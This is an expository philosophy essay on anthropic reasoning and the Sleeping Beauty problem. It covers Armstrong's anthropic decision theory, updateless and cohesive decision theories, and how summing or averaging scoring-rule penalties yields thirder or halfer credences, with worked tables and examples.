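The distinction between selfish and unselfish agents helps resolve Bostrom's thought experiment about a philosopher who is almost certain that the more populous of two possible universes is the real one. In Armstrong's version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. If the philosophers are psychologically selfish, each should bet on the large universe only at even odds, because a correct bet pays each of them once. If they add up everyone's winnings, they should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a correct bet pays out a trillion trillion times. Neither kind of philosopher needs to assign the large universe a higher probability than the physicists do.

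### Duplicates who are not quite alike

Two agents who differ slightly cannot assume that they will make the same decision. Armstrong extends the method to them using linkings. A linking is any restriction on the decisions the agents could jointly reach, such as "they will decide alike" or "they will decide in opposite ways". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

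In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If both believe they will make the same choice, each compares cooperating together with defecting together and cooperates, so the belief comes true. If both instead believe they will make opposite choices, each compares cooperating alone with defecting alone and defects, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

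An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility on that assumption, using the world probabilities. Armstrong compares this to wearing a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. A common ancestor of all the agents would want each of them to take the brand, even though no agent would take it for its causal effects alone. The belief that the agents will decide independently can also be a self-confirming linking, and Armstrong describes causal decision theory this way.

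In Armstrong's example, the agents offered the coupon serve the same cause, but each also has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth an extra 5p to her. The agents can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or above about 72p, but not if it is in between. At 68p, an agent who likes the colour would buy if she expected the other to do the same, but one who does not would refuse, because buying would lose the cause an expected 2p. If they do not assume that they will decide alike, neither buys at 68p, so they do decide alike.

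Armstrong leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain to hold. Agents who like the colour may prefer a different linking from those who do not, and it is unclear whether they should choose a linking before or after they learn whether they like it.

This is part of a larger problem about dividing the gains. Suppose two agents can follow one joint plan that gives them £6 and £2, or another that gives them £2 and £6, and that they get nothing if they act independently. Either plan is better for both agents than no plan, and either would work if both expected it, but they prefer different ones. Identical agents avoid the problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both use the same strategy. For agents who differ, Armstrong assumes an agreed way to share the gains. Without one, the theory does not determine which plan to follow, so Armstrong presents this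 extension as useful in practice rather than as a requirement of rationality.

### The link to updateless decision theory

In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, Armstrong called the theory "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems", with fewer and more natural assumptions. UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program and the universe as a larger program that may run it in several places. When the agent chooses an output for a given input, it determines what happens everywhere it receives that input. Monday and Tuesday are two such places for Beauty, so she makes one choice that takes effect twice. A later post, *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), says "You're all your copies at once" and advises her to act as if there were no fact about which day it is until she finds out.

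*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the procedure formally. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and chooses the mapping with the highest. It then only has to look up the output for the input it receives. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) points out that such an agent does not need to choose between SIA and SSA, because its actions do not depend on its credences after waking.

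The agent has to choose its policy as a whole. Dai's first version of the theory chose the best output for each input separately, and the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where this fails. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent thinks there is less than a 1/3 chance that it would have chosen $20 in the other case, $10 has the higher expected value, so it chooses $10. Dai's revised version chooses both answers together and always takes the $20. Beauty has the same evidence at every awakening, so she cannot make this mistake, but duplicates who saw different room numbers could.

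UDT has a much wider scope than Armstrong's theory. An updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including commitments for situations it never imagined. It also needs a way to estimate what its own program would do on inputs it has not received. According to the LessWrong page, nobody has worked out a proper theory of this uncertainty.

### When nobody made the commitment

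Suppose the researchers explain the experiment to Beauty only after she wakes. They offer her the coupon at 60p, and she wants to raise money for a cause. If she had known about the experiment on Sunday, she would have committed herself to buying.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding oneself. In the first, the agent has an extra option, such as handing the decision to someone else, that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out the plan when the time comes. Armstrong's examples include both, since leaving money with a third party is an extra option and resolving to be consistent takes willpower. But willpower helps only if the agent's theory of rational choice lets her carry out the plan. An agent who always maximizes expected utility by her current beliefs will abandon any plan that no longer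 maximizes it, however strong her will.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that agents who do badly only because they cannot bind themselves are not irrational. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. They attribute her loss to her inability to bind herself rather than to the theory she follows.

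Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem. The ability to bind oneself would be useful, as omniscience would, but that does not excuse a theory that gives bad results for people who lack it. If every theory led Eve to disaster, that would not count against any one of them. But some theories avoid disaster, including one Meacham describes, cohesive decision theory, under which people should do whatever they would have bound themselves to do.

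In cohesive decision theory, an agent evaluates each complete strategy using her initial credences, then takes the action that the best strategy assigns to her present situation, even if she made no plan beforehand. A Beauty who learns about the experiment only on waking should therefore buy the coupon at 60p.

Some philosophers have asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial credences instead of their current ones. He answers that this objection assumes the point in dispute, that reasonable acts are those that maximize expected utility by current credences. Under the theory, what people learn can still affect how they should act, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

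The people in the incubator have no earlier credences to return to, so Meacham suggests using the credences that an agent ought to have with no evidence at all. These would give the coin its probability of 1/2 even if no one had ever held that credence. He also describes a version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and picks the best overall assignment, so that people with no shared past can act on a common plan. Armstrong gets a similar result from irrelevant outside details. Meacham's approach relies on the strong assumption that there is one correct set of credences for a mind with no evidence.

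Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has some odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Duplicates who did not trust one another could face the same problem. If Beauty bought the coupon at 60p on Monday but refused it on Tuesday, she would expect to lose 10p instead of gaining 10p. Identical duplicates have no reason to doubt one another in this way, but duplicates who are only similar may.

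Schwarz objects to inferring that an act is a rational decision from the fact that it is rational to bind yourself to it in advance. He uses Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one, and a reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that anyone who can bind themselves to take one box before the prediction should do so. But he argues that they then carry out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision, so their behaviour doesn't show that taking one box would be a rational decision for someone who wasn't bound.

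Schwarz also denies that we would do better by binding ourselves in advance for situations we do not foresee. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you are the kind of person who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but people disposed to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. Without knowing which case is more likely, we cannot say which disposition pays better. A commenter replied that ordinary life often rewards people who are predictably trustworthy, whereas cases like Newcomb's Revenge are rare. Schwarz answered that everyday cases may not resemble Newcomb's problem, since real people also care about one another, their integrity and their reputation.

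Newcomb's Revenge is an objection to adopting a general disposition without knowing what one will face. It has little force against the Beauty who plans on Sunday, because she knows what the experiment involves. Schwarz's point about automatons matters more for the Beauty who made no plan. She needs a reason to buy at 60p that holds when she decides, and "I would have committed myself to it" gives her one only if she already accepts a theory like Meacham's.

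Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that a loss foreseeable from some earlier standpoint is irrelevant to a person who never occupied that standpoint, which includes anyone with no earlier self. Such a person may still have good reason to start following fixed policies, but should judge them by the beliefs they have when they start, including anything they have already inferred from their own existence.

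On this view, Beauty's Sunday plan is safe, but the people in the incubator formed their earliest credences inside a room. Before choosing a policy, they would have to decide whether to start with a credence in heads of 1/3 or 1/2, which is the dispute the method was meant to avoid. They can start from the agreed 1/2 only by relying on irrelevant outside details or on an assumption like Meacham's.

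### When a selfish copy rejects the plan

A real plan can also fail if the later self no longer shares its aims. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty cares equally about all her future awakenings and adds up their winnings. She plans to buy at 60p, for an expected gain of 10p. If she wakes psychologically selfish, the same purchase has an expected value of −10p, and she will refuse despite her Sunday resolution unless something forces her to keep to the plan, such as having already handed the money to a third party.

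A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) describes a similar conflict in someone who is selfish throughout. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist has an equal chance of becoming either copy, so the first option is worth 1/2 a unit on average and the second is worth 1. The egoist therefore hopes the copy will choose the second. But the choosing copy knows which one it is, and takes the 1 unit for itself. This gives the egoist a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

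Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. Its values could depend on its own perceptions, they could contain a fixed description of the individual it cares about, or they could change as it learns which individual it is. Only an agent with a fixed description would not want to change itself, and humans are not born with such a description. A person who noticed the conflict could freeze their present selfish values and plan from those. They could also decide that letting their values change with their observations was a mistake, and return to their earlier values. But someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all, and Dai does not know which course is right.

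## Computing the best report when scores are summed or averaged

Once Beauty has decided whose penalties to count and how to combine them, a short formula gives her best report under any strictly proper scoring rule.

### The weighting formula

For a claim about the coin, all the awakenings in a world incur the same penalty, because they make the same report and the claim is true for all of them or for none. Combining their penalties therefore multiplies that penalty by a weight, which on tails is 2 for summing and 1 for averaging.

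Let *s*₁(*r*) be the penalty for reporting *r* if the claim is true, and *s*₀(*r*) the penalty if it is false. Multiply each world's probability by its weight. Let *A* be the total for the worlds where the claim is true, and *B* the total for the worlds where it is false. The expected combined penalty is

*A* *s*₁(*r*) + *B* *s*₀(*r*),

which equals *A* + *B* times

[*A*/(*A* + *B*)] *s*₁(*r*) + [*B*/(*A* + *B*)] *s*₀(*r*).

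This last expression is the expected penalty of an ordinary forecaster whose credence in the claim is *A*/(*A* + *B*). Under a strictly proper rule, only a report of *A*/(*A* + *B*) minimizes that penalty, so Beauty's best report is also *A*/(*A* + *B*), the weighted share of the worlds where the claim is true.

For heads, *A* is 1/2 under both methods. Summing makes *B* equal to 1/2 × 2 = 1, so the best report is 1/3. Averaging makes *B* equal to 1/2, so the best report is 1/2. If the coin landed heads two times in three, the best report would be 1/2 under summing and 2/3 under averaging.

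Summing penalties can make the best report for heads very low even when the coin is strongly biased towards heads. Kierland and Monton imagine that God tosses such a coin and creates 999 duplicates of Beauty if it lands tails. If heads has a probability of 0.9, the best report is 0.9 when the duplicates average their penalties, but 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 0.009, when they sum them.

The two methods can disagree only if the number of duplicates varies from world to world. If every world has the same number, summing multiplies *A* and *B* by that number, which then cancels. Kierland and Monton give the example of Alice, who has an opinion about a coin at two different times whichever way it lands. The coin lands heads two times in three, so her best report is 2/3 by either method. In Ackermans's version, Beauty dreams on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both methods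 give heads 1/2 while she is dreaming.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) states the formula for forecasts of any quantity. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. The paper warns against judging forecasters only after a disaster, which amounts to giving all other outcomes a weight of zero. In its simulation, one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and a second added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. The average squared error was 0.67 for the first and 6.96 for the second. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, it was 2.12 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the second forecaster looked better.

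Summing also gives one outcome extra weight, since an error on tails counts twice. This weight gives an ordinary forecaster, who already has a credence, a reason to misreport it. But Beauty's credence on waking is in dispute, so calling her report of 1/3 a distortion assumes that her credence is 1/2.

### Beauty's penalties for heads

Kierland and Monton worked out the expected Brier penalties for the thirder's and halfer's reports. If Beauty sums the penalties and reports 1/3, the expected total is

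1/2 × (2/3)² + 1/2 × 2 × (1/3)² = 1/3,

compared with 3/8 for a report of 1/2. If she averages them, a report of 1/3 costs

1/2 × (2/3)² + 1/2 × (1/3)² = 5/18,

compared with 1/4 for a report of 1/2. For any report *r*, the expected penalty is 1/3 + 3/2 × (*r* − 1/3)² with summing and 1/4 + (*r* − 1/2)² with averaging.

In *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, De Bona (2025) extends their result from the Brier score to every strictly proper rule. The table includes the logarithmic score for comparison.

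| Report of heads | Brier, summed | Brier, averaged | Logarithmic, summed | Logarithmic, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.981 | 0.837 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| 0.4 | 0.340 | 0.260 | 0.969 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.040 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.260 | 1.172 | 0.714 |

Summed figures are larger than averaged ones because they include more penalties, so we can't judge which method is better by comparing them.

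De Bona also mentions combining the penalties with the Euclidean norm, which treats Monday's and Tuesday's penalties as the coordinates of a point and takes its distance from the origin. Two equal penalties of *s* then combine to √2 × *s*, so tails has a weight of √2 and the best report of heads is 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414. Counting only the larger penalty gives tails a weight of 1, so the best report is 1/2 again.

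The formula works only if the weight is a fixed number. If Beauty multiplied the two tails penalties together, her best report for heads would be about 0.59 under the Brier score and 0.45 under the logarithmic score, so she would have to choose a scoring rule before she could have a credence.

### Scoring "today is Monday"

On tails, "today is Monday" is true at one awakening and false at the other, so the two penalties differ even though the reports are the same. We therefore have to weight awakenings instead of worlds. Summing gives each awakening the full probability of its world, and averaging divides that probability equally among the world's awakenings. The best report is the total weight of the awakenings at which the claim is true, divided by the total weight of all awakenings.

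| Awakening | Weight when summing | Weight when averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When Beauty sums her scores, the Monday awakenings have a weight of 1 out of a total of 3/2, so her best report for Monday is 2/3, the credence SIA recommends. When she averages them, the Monday awakenings have a weight of 3/4 out of a total of 1, so her best report is 3/4, the credence SSA recommends.

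The Euclidean norm handles the report of Monday badly. On tails it combines two unequal penalties, so the result is no longer a fixed multiple of either, and the best report depends on the scoring rule. It is about 0.603 under the Brier score and 0.618 under the logarithmic score. Together with a report of 0.414 for heads, the Brier figure implies a credence of 0.19 in tails-and-Monday and 0.40 in tails-and-Tuesday, even though nothing in Beauty's evidence favours Tuesday over Monday if the coin landed tails. Summing and averaging avoid this result because they treat the two tails awakenings alike.

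### Which awakenings belong in the average?

The instruction to "average the penalties" is incomplete. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday a little while after she wakes, and let *q* be the credence in heads that she plans to report then. If the coin lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, when nobody tells her that it is Monday. She can then infer that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed tails, so she reports 0 for heads and incurs no penalty.

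If she sums the penalties, her expected total is (1 − *q*)²/2 + *q*²/2, and her best report is 1/2.

If she averages, she could count only the awakenings at which she has been told that it is Monday. Each world has one such awakening, so the calculation is the same as for summing and the answer is again 1/2. Kierland and Monton reach this result, as does Builes in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*.

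Or she could average over all the awakenings in each world, as Schwarz does. On tails, her perfect report on Tuesday halves the average penalty, so her expected penalty is (1 − *q*)²/2 + *q*²/4, and her best report is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Schwarz shows that this result holds even if she settles the whole plan on Sunday and learns the day as soon as she wakes.

Before she learns the day, both kinds of averaging give heads 1/2. After she hears that it is Monday, one still gives 1/2, the double-halfer's answer, and the other gives 2/3, Lewis's answer. Summing gives the thirder's answers at both times.

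The choice also determines whether Beauty's planned reports are related by conditionalization. Summing and averaging over all awakenings both give an awakening the same weight whatever she knows. If the average covers only awakenings with the same evidence, the weight can change when she learns more. Tails-and-Monday has a weight of 1/4 while she cannot tell the days apart and 1/2 once she can, because Tuesday is no longer in the average.

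Builes describes a general rule for this last kind of averaging, which the philosopher Briggs derived in 2010. Beauty finds the strongest claim her evidence implies about the world as a whole, leaving out her own position in it, and conditionalizes her original credences on that claim. "It is Monday and I am awake" implies only that she is awake at some point on Monday. She was certain of that from the start, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

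The rule has a surprising consequence in a variant that Kierland and Monton describe for another purpose. Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one of the two days and red on the other, and each order is equally likely. She wakes up in blue. There are four worlds, each with a probability of 1/4:

| World | Awakenings in blue | Awakenings in all |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, blue on Monday | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, red on Monday | 0 | 1 |
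| Tails, blue on Monday | 1 | 2 |
| Tails, red on Monday | 1 | 2 |

If Beauty averages only over awakenings in blue, each of the three worlds that contain one has a weight of 1/4, so her best report of heads is 1/3. By symmetry, it is also 1/3 if she wakes up in red. So she would report 1/2 in plain pyjamas but 1/3 in coloured ones. If she averages over all awakenings, heads has a weight of 1/4 and the two tails worlds have 1/8 each, so her best report stays at 1/2. Kierland and Monton say that the pyjamas change nothing essential. To agree with them, an averager has to count the other awakening here, but counting it in the Monday case gives 2/3, which they find implausible.

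### When the drug wears off

To average over all awakenings, we have to decide when the experiment ends. Schwarz averages over every occasion on which Beauty forms new beliefs directly from her Sunday ones, and Ackermans points out that which occasions count depends on when the researchers give her the drug. In Schwarz's version, they erase her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails, whereas in Lewis's version they erase it either way. If the coin lands heads in Lewis's version, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday and wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday, so the average should include Wednesday too. In Elga's version, she forgets every awakening.

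| Version | Days averaged on heads | Days averaged on tails | Best report of heads on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| Elga | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |

On Wednesday Beauty knows what day it is and can make a separate report, so Wednesday should not affect what she reports on Monday. It does so only because it changes the number she divides by when her scores are averaged.

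Ackermans greatly increases the effect by having the researchers wake Beauty on a million consecutive days if the coin lands tails. They erase her memory each time, but from the third day onwards they tell her the date as soon as she wakes. Her first two awakenings are like those in the original problem. If the coin lands tails, each of them counts for a millionth of her average score, so her best report for heads is about 0.999998.

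As a remedy, Ackermans proposes averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This restores 1/2 in all three versions and in the million-day case, but it also gives 1/3 in the coloured pyjamas case.

Ackermans finds a further problem with averaging. Suppose that Beauty, once awake, will conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday. If she wakes with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each tails awakening, her credence in heads will then rise to 2/3, although on Sunday she would have chosen 1/2 for that later report. If she gives both reports equal weight, she has to compromise. Under the Brier score, her best waking credence in heads is about 0.42, which rises to 0.56 when she learns that it is Monday. Another scoring rule would give a different compromise, because her first report now partly determines her second. An agent who sums the penalties has no such conflict, since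 conditionalizing takes her from 1/3 to the 1/2 she planned.

### Observers whose reports are not linked

An average can also include other people's penalties. Suppose *m* observers exist whichever way the coin lands, and their reports are unconnected to Beauty's. If she sums everyone's penalties, the observers add an amount she cannot change, so her best report of heads is still 1/3.

If she averages, they add to the number she divides by. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on *r*, her expected penalty is

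(1/2) × (1 − *r*)²/(1 + *m*) + (1/2) × 2*r*²/(2 + *m*).

By the weighting formula, the best report is

(2 + *m*)/(4 + 3*m*).

This is 1/2 with no observers, 3/7 with one, 0.353 with ten and 0.336 with a hundred, and it falls towards 1/3 as *m* grows. It also equals 1 minus the highest price that the averaging Beauty would pay for a coupon with *m* bystanders. With one observer, the formula matches Elga's version, where each world has one more report, on Wednesday.

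The answer approaches 1/3 as the number of added observers grows, because the ratio between the two populations approaches 1. With a hundred added observers, Beauty divides the total score by 101 on heads and 102 on tails. Dividing by such similar numbers barely changes the relative weight of heads and tails, so averaging gives nearly the same answer as summing.

If the number of observers depends on the coin, the best report can fall outside the range from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose there are no observers on heads and 98 on tails. Beauty's penalty then has full weight in the average on heads, while her two penalties on tails have a combined weight of only 2/100. Her best report for heads is therefore 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

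Armstrong explains in *Anthropics and Fermi* that averaging in this way gives less weight to worlds where a larger share of the estimates are unlinked. He suggests averaging over exactly those estimates that are linked to one's own, a natural choice that excludes the bystanders and gives 1/2 again.

Averaging over linked reports might also solve the pyjama case. By symmetry, Beauty makes the same report in blue as in red, so the average could include both awakenings and keep heads at 1/2. It could still leave out Tuesday when she knows that it is Monday, since her reports on those two days differ. But this works only if the symmetry is exact. If her probability of wearing blue on Monday were 0.51, the two reports would no longer have to match. Counting only matching reports would then lower her best report of heads in blue from 1/2 to about 0.34.

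Summing also requires a choice, but only about which of the linked reports to count. If God creates a second Beauty on tails, each Beauty could add up both Beauties' penalties, which makes 1/3 the best report for heads. But Kierland and Monton, and also Builes, note that a Beauty who counts only her own penalties has one whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she should report 1/2.

### Is there another civilisation in our galaxy?

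In Armstrong's question about alien civilisations, each copy's penalty depends on whether its own galaxy contains one. If the universe certainly contains two copies and only one of them shares its galaxy with aliens, summing and averaging the penalties both give a best report of 1/2.

Summing and averaging scores can give different best reports when the number of copies is uncertain. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of universe. In the first, there is one copy of us, with no neighbours. In the second, there are ten copies in ten galaxies, and four have neighbours.

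- Summing counts each copy equally, because the two universes are equally likely. Four of the eleven possible copies have neighbours, so the best report is 4/11, or about 0.36.
- Averaging gives each universe half the total weight. Nobody has neighbours in the quiet universe and 4/10 of the copies do in the busy one, so the best report is 1/2 × 4/10 = 0.2.

Suppose each universe also contains 90 astronomers who live on very different planets and whose estimates have no link with ours. The summed answer does not change. If we include them in the average, we divide by 91 in the quiet universe and 100 in the busy one, and the best report rises from 0.2 to 0.36, just below the summed answer.

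What counts as a copy also matters. Armstrong leaves out Boltzmann brains, minds that form from random fluctuations and have false memories of a past. They do not live in the galaxy they believe they live in, so there is no correct outcome to score their reports against. One reader objected that some of them might suspect what they are. Simulated copies are harder to classify, because they might discover simulated aliens in their simulated galaxies. Armstrong thinks including them and leaving them out are both reasonable.

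That decision can change the answer as much as the choice between summing and averaging does. Suppose the busy universe also contains ten simulated copies of us, none of whom will find aliens. Including them lowers the summed answer from 0.36 to 4/21, or about 0.19, and the averaged answer from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Repeating the experiment

De Bona considers a Beauty who goes through the experiment *n* times, once a week with a new coin each time, and remembers none of her earlier awakenings. Each time she wakes, she reports a credence that this week's coin landed heads. There are now three simple ways to combine her penalties over the whole series:

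| Method | One run | Two runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all awakenings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average within each week, then add up the weeks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average over all awakenings in the series | 1/2 | 5/12 | close to 1/3 |

The first two methods treat each week separately, so the number of weeks makes no difference. The third method links the weeks, because the outcome of one toss changes the number of awakenings by which Beauty divides the penalties from the others. Suppose the first toss lands heads. That week's penalty has a weight of one half in the average if the second toss also lands heads, but one third if it lands tails.

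By the weighting formula, the best report under the third method is the share of awakenings that follow heads, averaged over all possible sequences of tosses. This is 5/12 for two runs, which is Bostrom's figure, and about 0.388 for three runs, 0.349 for ten and 0.335 for a hundred.

De Bona uses the law of large numbers to explain the limit. In a long series, about half of the tosses almost certainly land tails, so *n* runs produce about *n*/2 awakenings after heads and *n* after tails. About a third of all awakenings therefore follow heads. The total number of awakenings is close to 3*n*/2 in nearly every world, so dividing by it makes little difference, just as when there are many bystanders.

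## Arguments for summing and for averaging

The weighting formula determines Beauty's best report once she has chosen to sum or to average, but it doesn't determine which she should choose. Kierland and Monton describe how a supporter of each method would argue.

Summing suits a Beauty who cares about the accuracy of every opinion she holds during the experiment. If the coin lands tails and she reports 1/2 for heads, she is off by a half on Monday and again on Tuesday. Similarly, a doctor who gives two patients the same wrong diagnosis has made two mistakes, even if she forgets the first patient before seeing the second.

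Averaging suits a Beauty who cares only about the accuracy of her current credence. If she knew which awakening this was, she would minimize the expected penalty for that awakening alone. Since she doesn't know, her best guess at the penalty on tails is the mean of the penalties for Monday and Tuesday.

The argument for averaging reaches 1/2 only if Beauty still gives heads and tails the weights they had on Sunday, and halfers and thirders disagree about whether she should. A thirder can also care only about her present opinion. She thinks this awakening has a 1/3 chance of following heads, so she expects a penalty of (1 − *r*)²/3 + 2*r*²/3, which is lowest when she reports 1/3. If Beauty plans on Sunday, she can use Sunday's weights without begging the question, but she has no present awakening to care about then, so she needs some other reason to average.

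Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive, and they allow Beauty to adopt either goal. They would rather attribute the long disagreement to a difference in goals than to a mistake by one side. De Bona, who extended their results to other scoring rules, doesn't take a side either.

### When the duplicates are different people

They are less permissive about the version in which God creates a second Beauty on tails, where they think 1/2 is the correct answer. They argue that a believer should try to fit her own beliefs to the world, and should not make them less accurate for the sake of someone else's accuracy. Beauty doesn't know which of the two people she is, so she should average over both.

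She might still have a moral reason to choose 1/3. Suppose each Beauty will suffer pain in proportion to her Brier penalty. A utilitarian planning on Sunday wants to minimize total pain, so she will prefer that both Beauties have a credence of 1/3. Kierland and Monton are not troubled by this, because they expect moral and epistemic goals to conflict sometimes.

Kierland and Monton's distinction makes a credence about a coin depend on personal identity, which is awkward when identity is unclear. In an example from Schwarz, a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body while he sleeps and build a copy of him on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a copy on a second moon, called Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether such copies would be Fred. If the distinction is right, we must settle that question before we can say whether Fred may wake with a credence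 of 1/3 in heads.

### Causes and evidence

Kierland and Monton compare summing and averaging to the two answers to Newcomb's problem, which come from rival decision theories. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues for a closer connection: causal decision theorists should sum, and evidential decision theorists should average.

Briggs first changes how we calculate the expected penalty. Kierland and Monton weight each outcome by its objective chance, but an agent may not know the chances, or may have better information. If a trustworthy oracle says that a certain carbon-14 atom will decay within three months, the agent should not weight that outcome by its tiny chance. Briggs therefore weights each world by the agent's credence in it, setting aside beliefs about the agent's own position.

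Minimizing the total penalty then leads to the Thirder Rule, which multiplies the credence in each world by the number of positions the agent might occupy there and rescales the results. Minimizing the average leads to the Halfer Rule, described earlier for averaging over awakenings with the same evidence.

Suppose Beauty is already awake and considers changing her credence. A causal decision theorist counts only the change's effect on the penalty at this awakening, regardless of how many other awakenings there are. If each tails penalty counted for only half, she would gain by setting her credence in tails too low.

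An evidential decision theorist considers everything that her credence is evidence for. On tails, her present credence is conclusive evidence that she has the same credence at the other awakening, so she already counts the penalties at both awakenings when she evaluates a change in it. If each awakening also had full weight, she would gain by having too high a credence in tails, and averaging removes this incentive.

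Briggs admits that the argument mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but replies that arguments for having probabilistic credences nearly always do. The argument is weaker when Beauty chooses a policy on Sunday. If she commits to one report for both awakenings, she causes both penalties, so the two decision theories agree about what her choice affects. Neither theory determines whether she should add the penalties or average them.

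### Details that should not matter

Briggs also gives an argument for the Thirder Rule that does not depend on decision theory. An irrelevant detail should not change Beauty's credence in heads, but under the Halfer Rule it can. In the coloured pyjamas example, seeing either colour lowered her best report from 1/2 to 1/3.

Beauty can produce the same effect by herself if she tosses her own coin ten times whenever she wakes. Any given sequence has a 1/1,024 chance of coming up at one awakening, so it is nearly twice as likely to come up at least once if she wakes twice. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence that the researchers' coin landed heads drops to about 0.3334, whatever sequence she sees. Under the Thirder Rule, her credence is 1/3 both before and after the tosses.

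Conitzer (2016) argues in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that the rule sometimes prescribes credences that nobody could reasonably hold. A troubling case arises even when the number of awakenings is fixed. Suppose that Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, that on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday, and that each day she sees the result of a new toss of a fair coin. On Sunday, her credence that the two results will match is 1/2.

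When she wakes and sees heads, she can rule out only the pair tails-tails. The Halfer Rule then gives each of the other three pairs a credence of 1/3, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. Seeing tails has the same effect, so she knows on Sunday that she will wake up thinking a match unlikely. Summing avoids this. She sees heads twice in the heads-heads world, so that world gets twice the weight of each mixed world, and her credence in a match stays at 1/2.

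Averaging over both awakenings in each world also gives 1/2, since every world has two. The example is a problem only for those who average over awakenings with the same evidence, as the Halfer Rule does. They can avoid the problem by including the other awakening, but this has the same drawback as in the pyjama case.

### A dominance argument against halfers

Kim (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Current Chance Evidential Immodest Dominance Axiom*, argues that averaging does not favour halfers, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. He uses the chances on each day to work out the inaccuracy of Beauty's credences in all three possibilities (heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday).

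The researchers toss the coin on Monday night, so on Monday heads and tails each have a chance of 1/2, and the expected penalty is the mean of the penalties for the two Monday possibilities. If Beauty is awake on Tuesday, the coin has certainly landed tails. Her credences are the same at both awakenings, so the average penalty over the two equals the penalty at either one. The table adds up the squared errors for the three possibilities.

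| Heads-and-Monday | Tails-and-Monday | Tails-and-Tuesday | Expected penalty on Monday | Penalty on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.594 | 0.844 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 |

The first row has the halfer's usual credences. The second row dominates it because its penalty is lower on both days. The halfer favours heads on Monday, although heads and tails have equal chances. Replacing 1/2 and 1/4 with their mean, 3/8, lowers the penalty by 1/32 on either day.

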